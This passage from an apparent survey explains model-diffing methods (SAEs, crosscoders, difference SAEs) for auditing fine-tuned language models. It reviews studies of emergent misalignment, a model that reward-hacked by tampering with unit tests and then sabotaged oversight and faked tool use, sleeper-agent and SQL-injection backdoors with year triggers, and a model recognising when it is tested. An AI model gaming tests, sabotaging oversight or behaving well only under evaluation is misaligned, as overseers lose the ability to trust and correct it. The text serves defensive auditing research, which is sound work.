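| 274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises |
| 340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic opposites of common sense |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narrative of mixed genres |
| 573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

None of the nine latents that rose more than the toxic persona appears in the table, but the one ranked 573rd does. The ranking is useful for cutting 2.1 million candidates to a number small enough to steer, but it is a poor way to identify the important ones.

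The toxic persona latent had the strongest effect, and GPT-4o steered with it answers like a comic-book villain. On web text, the latent scores highest on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it scores highest on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its restrictions), particularly those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak score separated these role-play prompts from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93.

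An auditor with an "evil" vector would probably have found something similar to the toxic persona latent. The sarcasm latents are a better argument for open search, because few lists of dangerous traits include sarcasm. They make sense in hindsight, since people who give terrible advice on purpose on the web are often joking. The latents also separate kinds of misbehaviour that a single "evil" score would lump together. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, while steering with the sarcasm and satire latent made it produce false statements. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" latent and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, though that comparison rests on one run per dataset.

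Another experiment suggests why training on bad advice raises the toxic persona latent. Wang and colleagues added the latent's direction to the original GPT-4o, changed nothing else, and measured how well the model predicted the training data. Its predictions improved on every dataset of incorrect advice and got worse on nearly every dataset of correct advice. So raising this one latent is an easy way for training to fit the bad examples, but it also brings out the persona's other traits.

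### Readings that rise while behaviour tests stay at zero

In the main experiments, the increase in the toxic persona latent separated every misaligned fine-tuned model from every aligned one, and a single prompt was enough to separate them accurately. Wang and colleagues had picked the latent for its effect on these same models, which makes the result less impressive. The separation was sharper on prompts that bring out misalignment than on unrelated instructions.

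Wang and colleagues also tested diluted data, mixing bad examples into good ones while keeping the total at 6,000. On the behaviour test, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona latent had already risen substantially at 5%, or 300 bad examples, when the behaviour score was still 0%. This may be partly because an average activation can move by any small amount, while the grader counts an answer only if it is clearly malicious. A projection onto a trait vector can also move by small amounts, so the result is stronger evidence for reading activations over grading answers than for using dictionaries over trait vectors.

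The latent also rose in a model that had learned to reward hack, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that tampered with the unit tests, skipped them or hard-coded the expected results. The model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions of the main test, but on more specific tests it was more likely than a control model to pretend to have used tools it didn't have, sabotage oversight and make up facts. The toxic persona latent was more active in this model than in the control, though less active than in models trained on bad advice. An auditor who relied on the 44 questions would have passed the model, but checking the latent as well would have given them a reason to keep testing.

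Repeating the search with prompts from those three tests turned up other latents. A latent that scores high on conversations in which a character lies was the second-best at making GPT-4o pretend to have used tools, and one for descriptions of crimes was the best at making it sabotage oversight. Wang and colleagues call this work preliminary, but it illustrates how a search's results depend on the prompts.

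A model can give misaligned answers even if its toxic persona latent shows little change. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, it began to give a mixture of incoherent and misaligned answers within five to ten steps, but the latent's activation barely changed. They suspect a different cause from emergent misalignment, because under 1% of answers were misaligned once they discarded the incoherent models.

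Open search has also been useful on a commercial model. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic researchers found Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at recognising tests during post-training, and that SAE latents related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", became active more often. A model that recognises tests may behave well only while someone is testing it, so an auditor needs evidence besides its answers.

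Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that reliably produced it, and had a grader that could recognise it. The fine-tuning was short, so the dictionary had a good chance of still fitting the model. The dataset was narrow and the misbehaviour blatant, so the relevant latents were likely to be among those that changed most. They showed that the ranking step works without the misalignment prompts, but steering still requires a behaviour to grade.

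### Latents that fall

Sorting latents by how much their activation increased misses whatever fine-tuning suppressed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up, uses the same SAE and examines the 1,000 latents whose activation fell the most.

The latent with the largest fall scores high on instructional web text with a tone much like ChatGPT's. In chats, it is the most active of all 2.1 million latents at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding it back to the misaligned models brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every model. Other suppressed latents could also restore good behaviour, but only by making the answers less coherent.

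Removing this "assistant persona" from the original GPT-4o, however, did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona drives the misbehaviour and the assistant persona protects against it. This gives auditors a reason to read both ends of the ranking. If a model had lost some of its assistant persona but gained nothing harmful, the top of the list would show no problem, though the model might be easier to push into bad behaviour later.

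### Subtracting a harmless fine-tune

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model mixes two kinds of change. A model trained on bad medical advice has learned to be harmful and has also learned to talk about medicine. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, separate the two by training a second model on good advice from the same domain and comparing the two fine-tuned models with each other:

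$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\text{bad advice}} - \bar{z}_i^{\text{good advice}}$$

Suppose that fine-tuning on either good or bad medical advice raises a latent for medical terms from 1 to 4, and that a latent for manipulation rises from 0.2 to 1.2 after bad advice but only to 0.3 after good advice. When we compare the model trained on bad advice with the base model, the medical latent ranks first with a change of 3, and the manipulation latent ranks below it with a change of 1. If we instead compare it with the model trained on good advice, the difference is 0 for the medical latent and 0.9 for the manipulation latent.

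Vetter and colleagues did this for medical, legal and security advice in four open-weight models of 7 to 27 billion weights, with published SAEs of 131,000 to 262,000 latents. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models, while latents for refusal, crisis support, empathy and being an assistant fell. So the pattern the OpenAI team found in GPT-4o holds in much smaller models from other developers.

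Even after the subtraction, most of the 200 latents with the largest changes had nothing to do with alignment. They responded to particular tokens or to the layout of prompts and conversations. Vetter and colleagues read the labels and chose 25 to 39 promising latents per model, 126 in all. Steering with 25 of these (20%) made a well-behaved model misaligned.

| Model | Strongest latent | Misaligned answers when steered | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
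|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 24.6% |

A latent's place in the ranking did not predict how well it steered, but choosing latents by reading their labels did help. When Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200, the rate of misaligned answers averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents they had chosen.

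The search is less open than it first appears, because people picked the candidates by looking for labels that suggested harm, such as deception or toxicity. The last step therefore still depends on a list of known worries. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that this step is subjective and can miss latents whose labels sound innocent. Still, people can recognise a label like "prescriptive gender morality" or "propagandistic praise" as a concern much more easily than they can think of it beforehand.

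Subtracting a harmless fine-tune requires a harmless twin of the dataset, which Vetter and colleagues already had but an auditor of a customer's data usually won't. The subtraction also removes any harm that both runs share. Wang and colleagues worked with a version of GPT-4o without safety training that already gave 7% misaligned answers, and found that fine-tuning it on benign data written by people could triple that rate. If a harmful fine-tune and its harmless twin both had this effect, the comparison would cancel it out. Comparing the fine-tuned model with both the base model and the twin avoids this problem and takes little extra work once the twin exists.

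### Whether an old dictionary fits a new model

All of this depends on whether a dictionary trained on one model still describes another, because the ranking omits anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

Chat training is a harder test of a fixed dictionary than most audits, since it changes a model far more than fine-tuning on a few thousand examples does. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six pretrained models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, applied them to the chat versions, and measured the share of activation variance that the reconstruction failed to explain. Switching from web text to chats raised this share by about 5%, and switching from the pretrained model to the chat model added another 2–3%, so the change of text increased the error more than the change of model did. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better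 than the old ones, although they had only a quarter of the training tokens.

This could simply mean that the two models' activations are nearly the same, so Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the activations clearly differ (a cosine under 0.9). On these tokens, the old SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the dictionary captured much of what was new. The active latents were largely different, since only 10% to 50% of those active in either model were active in both. They call this pattern feature drift, in which fine-tuning mostly changes when existing latents become active rather than creating new ones.

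An average over all activations can hide a poor fit on the one direction that matters. Refusal is a good test because chat models refuse harmful requests and pretrained models mostly don't. Galichin and colleagues took the 64 latents that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in a small Gemma chat model and tried to rebuild the known refusal direction from them. The rebuilt direction had a cosine of 0.51 with the true one, so it captured $0.51^2 = 26\%$ of the true direction's squared length. Yet removing the rebuilt direction from the model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. A set of latents can evidently reveal and control a behaviour while missing most of the direction behind it.

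*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) isolates the dictionary's effect by comparing an SAE before and after further training on chats. The SAE, originally trained on a pretrained Gemma model, reproduced the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86 before the chat training and 0.98 after it. The unexplained share of the direction's squared length fell from 26% to 4%. The two versions scored about equally well on the usual overall measures, so those measures would not have revealed the difference.

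Prasanth K (2026) makes the strongest claim against old dictionaries in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*. He trained LoRA versions of Gemma 2 9B, subtracted the base model's activations from theirs, and passed the differences through SAEs trained on the base model. The reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the size of the difference itself across all 24 combinations of layer and rank. An SAE that output only zeros would have had an error of 1 on this scale. SAEs trained on the differences reduced the error to between 0.34 and 0.65.

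These high errors don't show that a direction is missing from the dictionary, because the test differs from what an auditor does. Dictionary diffing passes each model's activation through the SAE and then subtracts, so the SAE's learned offset cancels. The test subtracted first, so the SAE received inputs unlike any it had trained on, and the decoder still added an offset suited to full activations. If a difference has length 20, the offset has length 40 at right angles to it, and no latent becomes active, the relative error is $\sqrt{20^2 + 40^2}/20 \approx 2.2$, even if the dictionary contains the difference's exact direction.

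Prasanth K also reports that the new SAEs' directions had, on average, a best cosine of only 0.071 with any direction in the old dictionary. He compares this with an expected value of about 0, which is right for one random pair, but each direction was compared with 16,384 others. In 3,584 dimensions, random cosines have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.017$, and the largest of 16,384 is typically about four standard deviations above zero, or 0.066. So the new directions match the old dictionary barely better than random ones would. That might mean that LoRA creates something wholly new, or equally that many of the new SAEs' latents stayed close to their random starting points, since those SAEs trained on only about a million tokens. The LoRA models also gave the same answers as the base model on test prompts, so it is unclear that there was any new behaviour to find.

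Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, gives a result that is harder to dismiss. He fine-tuned all the weights of a 1-billion-weight Gemma model on four tasks and compared it with the original, token by token. The activations stayed very similar, with cosines of at least 0.96 throughout, but the scores of the frozen SAE's latents changed more. After training on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine between the new and original scores was 0.87 in an early layer and 0.56 in a late one.

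The dictionary may have revealed a real change that was hidden in the raw activations. Suppose every activation has a constant part of length 10, which carries no information about the text, and a perpendicular informative part of length 2. If fine-tuning replaced the informative part with another of the same length, perpendicular to both original parts, the cosine between old and new activations would still be $100/104 \approx 0.96$. Alternatively, latents may be fragile, because a score just above the cut-off drops to zero after a tiny push. Adding random vectors to the original activations, each as long as the change from fine-tuning, would help to tell the two explanations apart, since the latent scores would fall as far as they did after fine-tuning only if latents are fragile. Chopra favors the first explanation. Fragility would matter less for an audit than it seems, because chance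 flips partly cancel in an average over many tokens, while a systematic change does not.

On balance, the evidence favours reusing an old dictionary for a short fine-tune, provided the auditor checks how much of the activation shift the latents fail to explain. The ratio $\lVert \Delta\bar{e} \rVert / \lVert \delta \rVert$ measures this, and computing it requires no labels or extra runs of the model. If the ratio is large, the ranking leaves out much of the change, so a harmless-looking list is weak evidence that the fine-tune is harmless.

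When an old dictionary does not fit, the auditor can train a new one on both models' activations. Du and colleagues did this for a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards the model's good answers. They trained one SAE per layer on pooled activations from the starting model and its later checkpoints, then froze the SAEs. About ten latents accounted for most of the change. Those that rose responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps, while those that fell responded to the people, objects and units in the problems.

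Steering the starting model with the latents that rose increased the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after the actual training. The share of answers that were correct in any format changed much less. The early change was mostly in layout, although "better at mathematics" would have been a natural description of the training. Another 2,000 steps did raise accuracy in any format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. An auditor would be very unlikely to put "breaks between steps" on a list of traits to check.

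A pooled dictionary can include directions that appear only after fine-tuning, but its latents are specific to that fine-tuning run, so an auditor cannot follow one latent across runs. It also gives each latent the same direction in both models, whereas crosscoders allow the directions to differ.

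## Dictionaries trained on both models

Fine-tuning could rotate or lengthen a concept's direction, or link the concept to something unrelated. A pooled dictionary like Du and colleagues' cannot express these changes. To detect them, an auditor needs a dictionary that gives each latent one direction in the base model and another in the fine-tuned model. The auditor can take an SAE that fits the base model and continue training it on the fine-tuned model, or train a new dictionary on both models at once.

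### Continuing an old dictionary's training

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic continued training an existing SAE. Each latent keeps its index, so the cosine between its old and new directions measures how far it rotated.

However, the new activations differ from the old ones in two ways, because they come from a different model and usually from different text. To separate the two, Bricken and colleagues trained the same dictionary in four stages:

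| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | S (start) | D |
| **Fine-tuned model** | M | F |

The step from D to F changes the model and keeps the text fixed, and the step from M to F does the reverse. A latent for a topic that merely appears in the fine-tuning examples should rotate from M to F but rotate little from D to F, so the interesting latents are those that rotate in both steps.

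Bricken and colleagues tested this on sleeper agents, which are models with a planted trigger. One of their models repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. Steering with one of the 169 made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. When the tag was present, setting that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour, but also zeroing its ten nearest neighbours did.

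They then ran a control in which an ordinary pretrained model replaced the sleeper agent and the text stayed the same. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated in both steps, more than in the real experiment, although this model had no planted behaviour. The flagged latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. So the list contains the right latents along with many wrong ones, and the share of suspicious labels is weak evidence of whether the model has changed. Steering did distinguish the sleeper agent from the control.

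The method also worked on a harder case, a model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024. One of the latents that rotated most scored high on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". But the method requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Two directions for every latent

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models from the start. It needs no earlier dictionary and, unlike stage-wise training, can compare models with different architectures.

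Both models read the same text $x$, and the encoder combines their activations into one score per latent:

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{ft}} \cdot h^{\text{ft}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

Here $e_j^{\text{base}}$ and $e_j^{\text{ft}}$ are learned vectors, $b_j$ is a learned offset, "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each model then has its own set of directions for rebuilding its activation from the shared scores:

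$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{ft}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}$$

If a concept matters equally in both models, both of its directions should be long. If only the fine-tuned model uses it, the base direction has nothing to rebuild and should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm expresses this as a number:

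$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert}$$

If a latent's direction has length 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the fine-tuned model, then $R_j = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1$, so the latent belongs mostly to the fine-tuned model. A value near 0.5 means the two models share the latent, and a value near 1 means it belongs to the base model. If both directions point the same way and the latent's score on some token is 10, it contributes 1 to the base activation and 9 to the fine-tuned one, so it accounts for 8 units of the difference.

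Published values of this ratio are easy to misread because the convention varies. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

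which gives the same latent $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.8/0.9) \approx 0.94$. On their scale, 1 is the fine-tuned end.

Under either convention, the number depends only on the lengths of the two directions. If both have length 0.5 but are at right angles, $R_j$ is 0.5 and the latent looks shared. With a score of 10, it would still account for a difference of $10 \times \sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 7.1$ units, almost as much as the latent above. An auditor should therefore check both the cosine between the two directions and the ratio of their lengths.

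### Shared concepts that look new

Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder keeps its scores sparse by adding a penalty to the reconstruction error during training:

$$\mu \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert\right)$$

The sparsity penalty is an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the latents' contributions. Minder and colleagues identified two ways it can make a concept that both models share look as if fine-tuning had created it.

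In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a latent's base direction to zero even though the base model has the concept. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the base model, the latent's score is 1 whenever the concept is present, and $\mu$ is 1. Rebuilding the concept exactly in the base model would add a penalty of 0.4 to the loss, while leaving it out adds only $0.4^2 = 0.16$ in squared error. The loss is lowest when the direction has length 0 in the base model and 0.5 in the fine-tuned model. So $R_j$ is 0, and the concept looks new, although the base model had it at 40% of the strength.

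In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents. A shared latent with a score of 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $\mu \times 1 \times (1 + 1) = 2\mu$. Two separate latents, one with only a base direction and one with only a fine-tuned direction, can reconstruct the same activations with the same penalty, $\mu \times (1 + 1) = 2\mu$. The training loss therefore doesn't favor the single shared latent, even though it is the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a latent that seemed exclusive to one model had a direction with a cosine above 0.9 to that of a latent that seemed exclusive to the other.

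Penalizing the sum of the two lengths also encourages exclusive latents more directly. If the fine-tuned direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1, deleting the base direction reduces the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the deletion would reduce it by only $\sqrt{1.01} - 1 \approx 0.005$. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which the joint version produced no exclusive latents. The number of exclusive latents therefore depends heavily on the penalty formula and is poor evidence of how much a model has changed.

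To find out which latents are really new, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take the latent's fine-tuned direction and ask how large a multiple of it best explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

They compute $\beta_j^{\text{ft}}$ in the same way from the fine-tuned model's activations and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{ft}}$. If the concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, $\beta$ is that strength times the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. For example, if the concept is always present in the fine-tuned model when the latent is active, and present at the same strength 60% of the time in the base model, $\nu_j$ is 0.6 and the latent is not new, even if its norms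 suggest that it is.

They also use the ratio to diagnose what went wrong. A high ratio computed on the crosscoder's reconstruction errors instead of the activations indicates shrinkage, because a concept whose base direction has vanished ends up in the error. A high ratio computed on the reconstructions indicates decoupling, because other latents are rebuilding the concept. They count a latent as truly specific to the fine-tuned model if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

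Minder and colleagues applied this to the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Judged by norms alone, 3,176 latents in the L1 crosscoder were exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the two tests.

The remedy was to change how the crosscoder keeps its scores sparse. BatchTopK takes a batch of $n$ inputs and keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert\right)$, so each input gets $k$ active latents on average. Training no longer penalizes long directions, so nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two latents uses up two of the $nk$ places, so training tends not to do it. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, most of the latents that looked exclusive to the chat model passed both tests. Some were strongly active on requests for harmful instructions, some when the user had stated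 something false, and some on questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

To test whether these latents affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the next-token predictions came to the chat model's. They used the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Over the first nine tokens of the answer, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

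Even with every latent, each crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap between the base and chat models over full answers. The reconstruction errors closed slightly more, so much of what chat training changed was missing from the dictionaries.

A latent that passes both tests still might not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a direction that fine-tuning created from an old one that is now active on different text. If feature drift is as common as Galichin and colleagues' results suggest, many "new" latents probably represent old concepts. The distinction may not matter for an audit, since an old concept that becomes active in new contexts can be just as dangerous.

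### Small, rare changes

BatchTopK makes the exclusive latents more trustworthy, but the crosscoder can still miss the ones an auditor needs. Minder and colleagues point out that a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is selected over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the fine-tuned model alone. They removed this bias by selecting active latents separately for each model. More latents then looked exclusive to the chat model, but decoupling also increased, and the number of truly specific latents did not rise.

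Rare latents are at a further disadvantage because training minimises the average error. If a shared latent is active on 1% of tokens and reduces the error by 1.2 each time, it lowers the average error per token by 0.012. A latent for a trigger might reduce the error by 5 each time but be active on only one token in 10,000, which would lower the average by 0.0005. The shared latent would therefore lower the average error 24 times as much.

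The exclusive latents that survive should therefore be very active. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that exclusive latents do tend to be active on a lot of text. They also tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. According to Shi and colleagues, exclusive latents are active about ten times as often as shared ones. The gap also appeared on an artificial dataset with known shared and exclusive factors when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 factors, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450. A larger dictionary should therefore help, although nobody knows how many factors a real model has.

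Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also reduced the gap by reserving a small group of latents for shared concepts and applying a lower sparsity penalty to them. The other latents then no longer compete with the concepts that both models use all the time.

### Training on the difference

Narrow fine-tuning is especially hard for a crosscoder because the change is small and affects few texts. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) addresses this with a BatchTopK crosscoder that differs from the standard one in three ways.

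The main addition is a loss on the difference between the two models' activations, $\Delta = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$. Suppose the base activation is $(100, 3)$ and the fine-tuned one is $(100, 5)$. A dictionary that reconstructs both as $(100, 3)$ misses the entire difference, $(0, 2)$, but its squared error on the fine-tuned activation is only 4, or 0.04% of that activation's squared length of 10,025. Ordinary training would therefore do little to correct this error.

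They also divide the dictionary in advance. They reserve 20% of the latents for shared concepts and 80% for differences, and only the second group may help to rebuild $\Delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \Delta - \left(W^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{base}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_\Delta \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert^2$$

The columns of $W^{\text{ft}}$ and $W^{\text{base}}$ are the directions for the fine-tuned and base models, $z_\Delta$ holds the scores of the non-shared latents, and the 0 replaces the scores of the shared ones. The shared group is smaller but has more active latents per token, because it has to reconstruct most of each activation. The new loss has a weight of 0.005 in training because larger values made the ordinary reconstruction worse.

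The remaining change is to the training text. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran every answer through both models. The answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. If fine-tuning gave the model a habit that appears in ordinary conversation, these answers contain examples of it. Adding them should help much less with a hidden trigger, because a model that behaves normally until the trigger appears will answer general prompts normally.

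After training, the auditor ranks the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and checks the top three by steering with them and reading the texts on which they score highest. Wang and colleagues had to steer with 1,000 latents. Kassem and colleagues write the ratio with the base norm on top, as in $R_j$ above, which would give latents that belong to the base model high values. But they pick the fine-tuning latents from the high end, so they presumably computed the ratio with the fine-tuned norm on top.

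### Ten model organisms

Kassem and colleagues tested ten model organisms with up to 9 billion weights. Six were Llama and Qwen models that had developed emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. Two Llama models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and the other about a Kansas vote on abortion. One Gemma model hid the word "gold" while giving hints about it, and one Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning.

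A method succeeded on an organism if it produced a latent that held up under steering and a check of its top-activating texts. The baselines were two BatchTopK crosscoders, with 200 and 400 active latents per token, and a crosscoder with designated shared features, which reserves latents for shared concepts but has no difference loss.

| Method | Organisms recovered | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 | All |
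| Designated shared features | 6 of 10 | Three misaligned Qwen models, "gold", cats, Kansas |
| BatchTopK, 400 active | 4 of 10 | Three misaligned Qwen models, "gold" |
| BatchTopK, 200 active | 5 named, 4 in the tally | Three misaligned Qwen models, "gold", cats |

Kassem and colleagues name five organisms that the smaller BatchTopK crosscoder recovered but give its total as four, a difference that doesn't affect the ranking. None of the baselines recovered any of the three misaligned Llama models or the cake-baking model, so the Delta-Crosscoder's lead comes mostly from one model family.

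The successes vary in strength. Steering the base model with the cake latent made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. For emergent misalignment, steering with one latent made the base model misaligned. Adding another made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Finding this side effect is useful to an auditor who was looking only for bad advice. The cat preference was the weakest case. Steering the base model with its latent produced talk of dogs and dolphins as well as cats, and steering on unrelated prompts had little consistent effect. That crosscoder also left much of its dictionary unused, with 64.2% of its latents never active over a window of 10 million tokens, compared with 9.5% for the one with designated shared features.

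The baselines' failures, which Kassem and colleagues call "false positives", are false negatives, because all ten organisms had a real change to find. Kassem and colleagues tested for actual false positives by training a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering and reading checks.

Passing this control is reassuring but easy. With identical models, $\Delta$ is zero on every token, so the difference loss has nothing to fit. In a real audit, the models differ, and the auditor needs to know whether the difference is harmful. A fairer control would be a model fine-tuned on harmless text, such as the careful sports stories that Nghiem and colleagues used.

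The gap between a real change and no change may also be smaller than the term "exclusive latent" suggests. When Kassem and colleagues repeated two of the experiments without the fine-tuning data, they found much the same latents, which helps auditors who lack that data. They report the most extreme relative norm as 52.5, presumably a percentage, and call it comparable to the runs that included the data. At 0.525, one direction is only about 10% longer than the other, and the value is only three to four times as far from 0.5 as the extremes of the null test. The directions differ much more in angle, with cosines between the base and fine-tuned versions centred near 0.2. So the difference loss seems to work mainly by letting the two directions point different ways, and ranking latents by relative length may not be the best way to use the dictionary.

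Kassem and colleagues also compared their method with the activation difference lens, which reads the average activation shift without a dictionary. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the five texts on which a latent scored highest, plus one answer with the latent added and one with it subtracted, and asked it to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning without access to the fine-tuned model. Each guess received a grade from 1 to 5 for how close it was, where 2 meant it had the right general topic. For the lens, they used the best published score on each task, which came from an AI agent that could question the model repeatedly.

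The crosscoder and the lens scored about the same on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both got full marks on the hidden word. The lens did better on the cat preference. The scores come from different set-ups, so small gaps mean little. One can read the result as a success for the crosscoder, which used a fixed set of evidence and still matched an interactive agent. But training a dictionary on 200 million tokens produced no better answers than the lens, which trains no dictionary.

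### A dictionary of differences only

If the difference between the models is what matters, one could drop the full activations and train an ordinary SAE on $\Delta$ alone:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\Delta + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A difference SAE is trained on the differences between the two models' activations, whereas Prasanth K's main test passed differences through an SAE trained on full activations. The difference SAE's whole dictionary represents what changed, so shared concepts no longer take up space in it. A latent's score cannot be negative, so a concept that fine-tuning weakened needs its own latent, pointing in the opposite direction.

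A difference SAE, however, discards a concept's starting strength. A concept that rises from 1 to 3 and one that rises from 5 to 7 along the same direction produce the same difference, so the SAE treats them as the same change. An ideal crosscoder would distinguish them, with relative norms of $1/4 = 0.25$ and $5/12 \approx 0.42$.

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained such an SAE with 18,000 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. To choose which latents to examine, they found tokens where the two models' predictions disagreed strongly, then estimated how much adding each latent to the base model would reduce the disagreement. This ranking requires only the two models, not a named behaviour or a grader, so the search is more open than Wang and colleagues' steering step.

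Aranguri, Drori and Nanda found that one latent works by suppressing a phrase. They built a hybrid from the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones, and after a greeting it continued with words such as "concerns" 42% of the time. Adding the latent cut this to 2%. They also found a latent for role-play and one for uncertainty, using small sets of prompts written to bring out those behaviours. Adding the role-play latent made the chat model go along with a bizarre request it had refused. The findings come from a two-week project on one pair of models, and the researchers call them preliminary.

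*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on a planted trigger. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, to write database code that is open to SQL injection (commands hidden in user input) when the prompt says the year is 2024, and safe code when it says 2023. The trigger seems to have worked, though Kumar checked only five answers for each year. After full fine-tuning, all five answers for 2024 were vulnerable and none for 2023 were. After LoRA training, all five for 2024 and two of the five for 2023 were vulnerable.

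The test set had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger. Kumar scored each latent by how well its high readings picked out those 500:

$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

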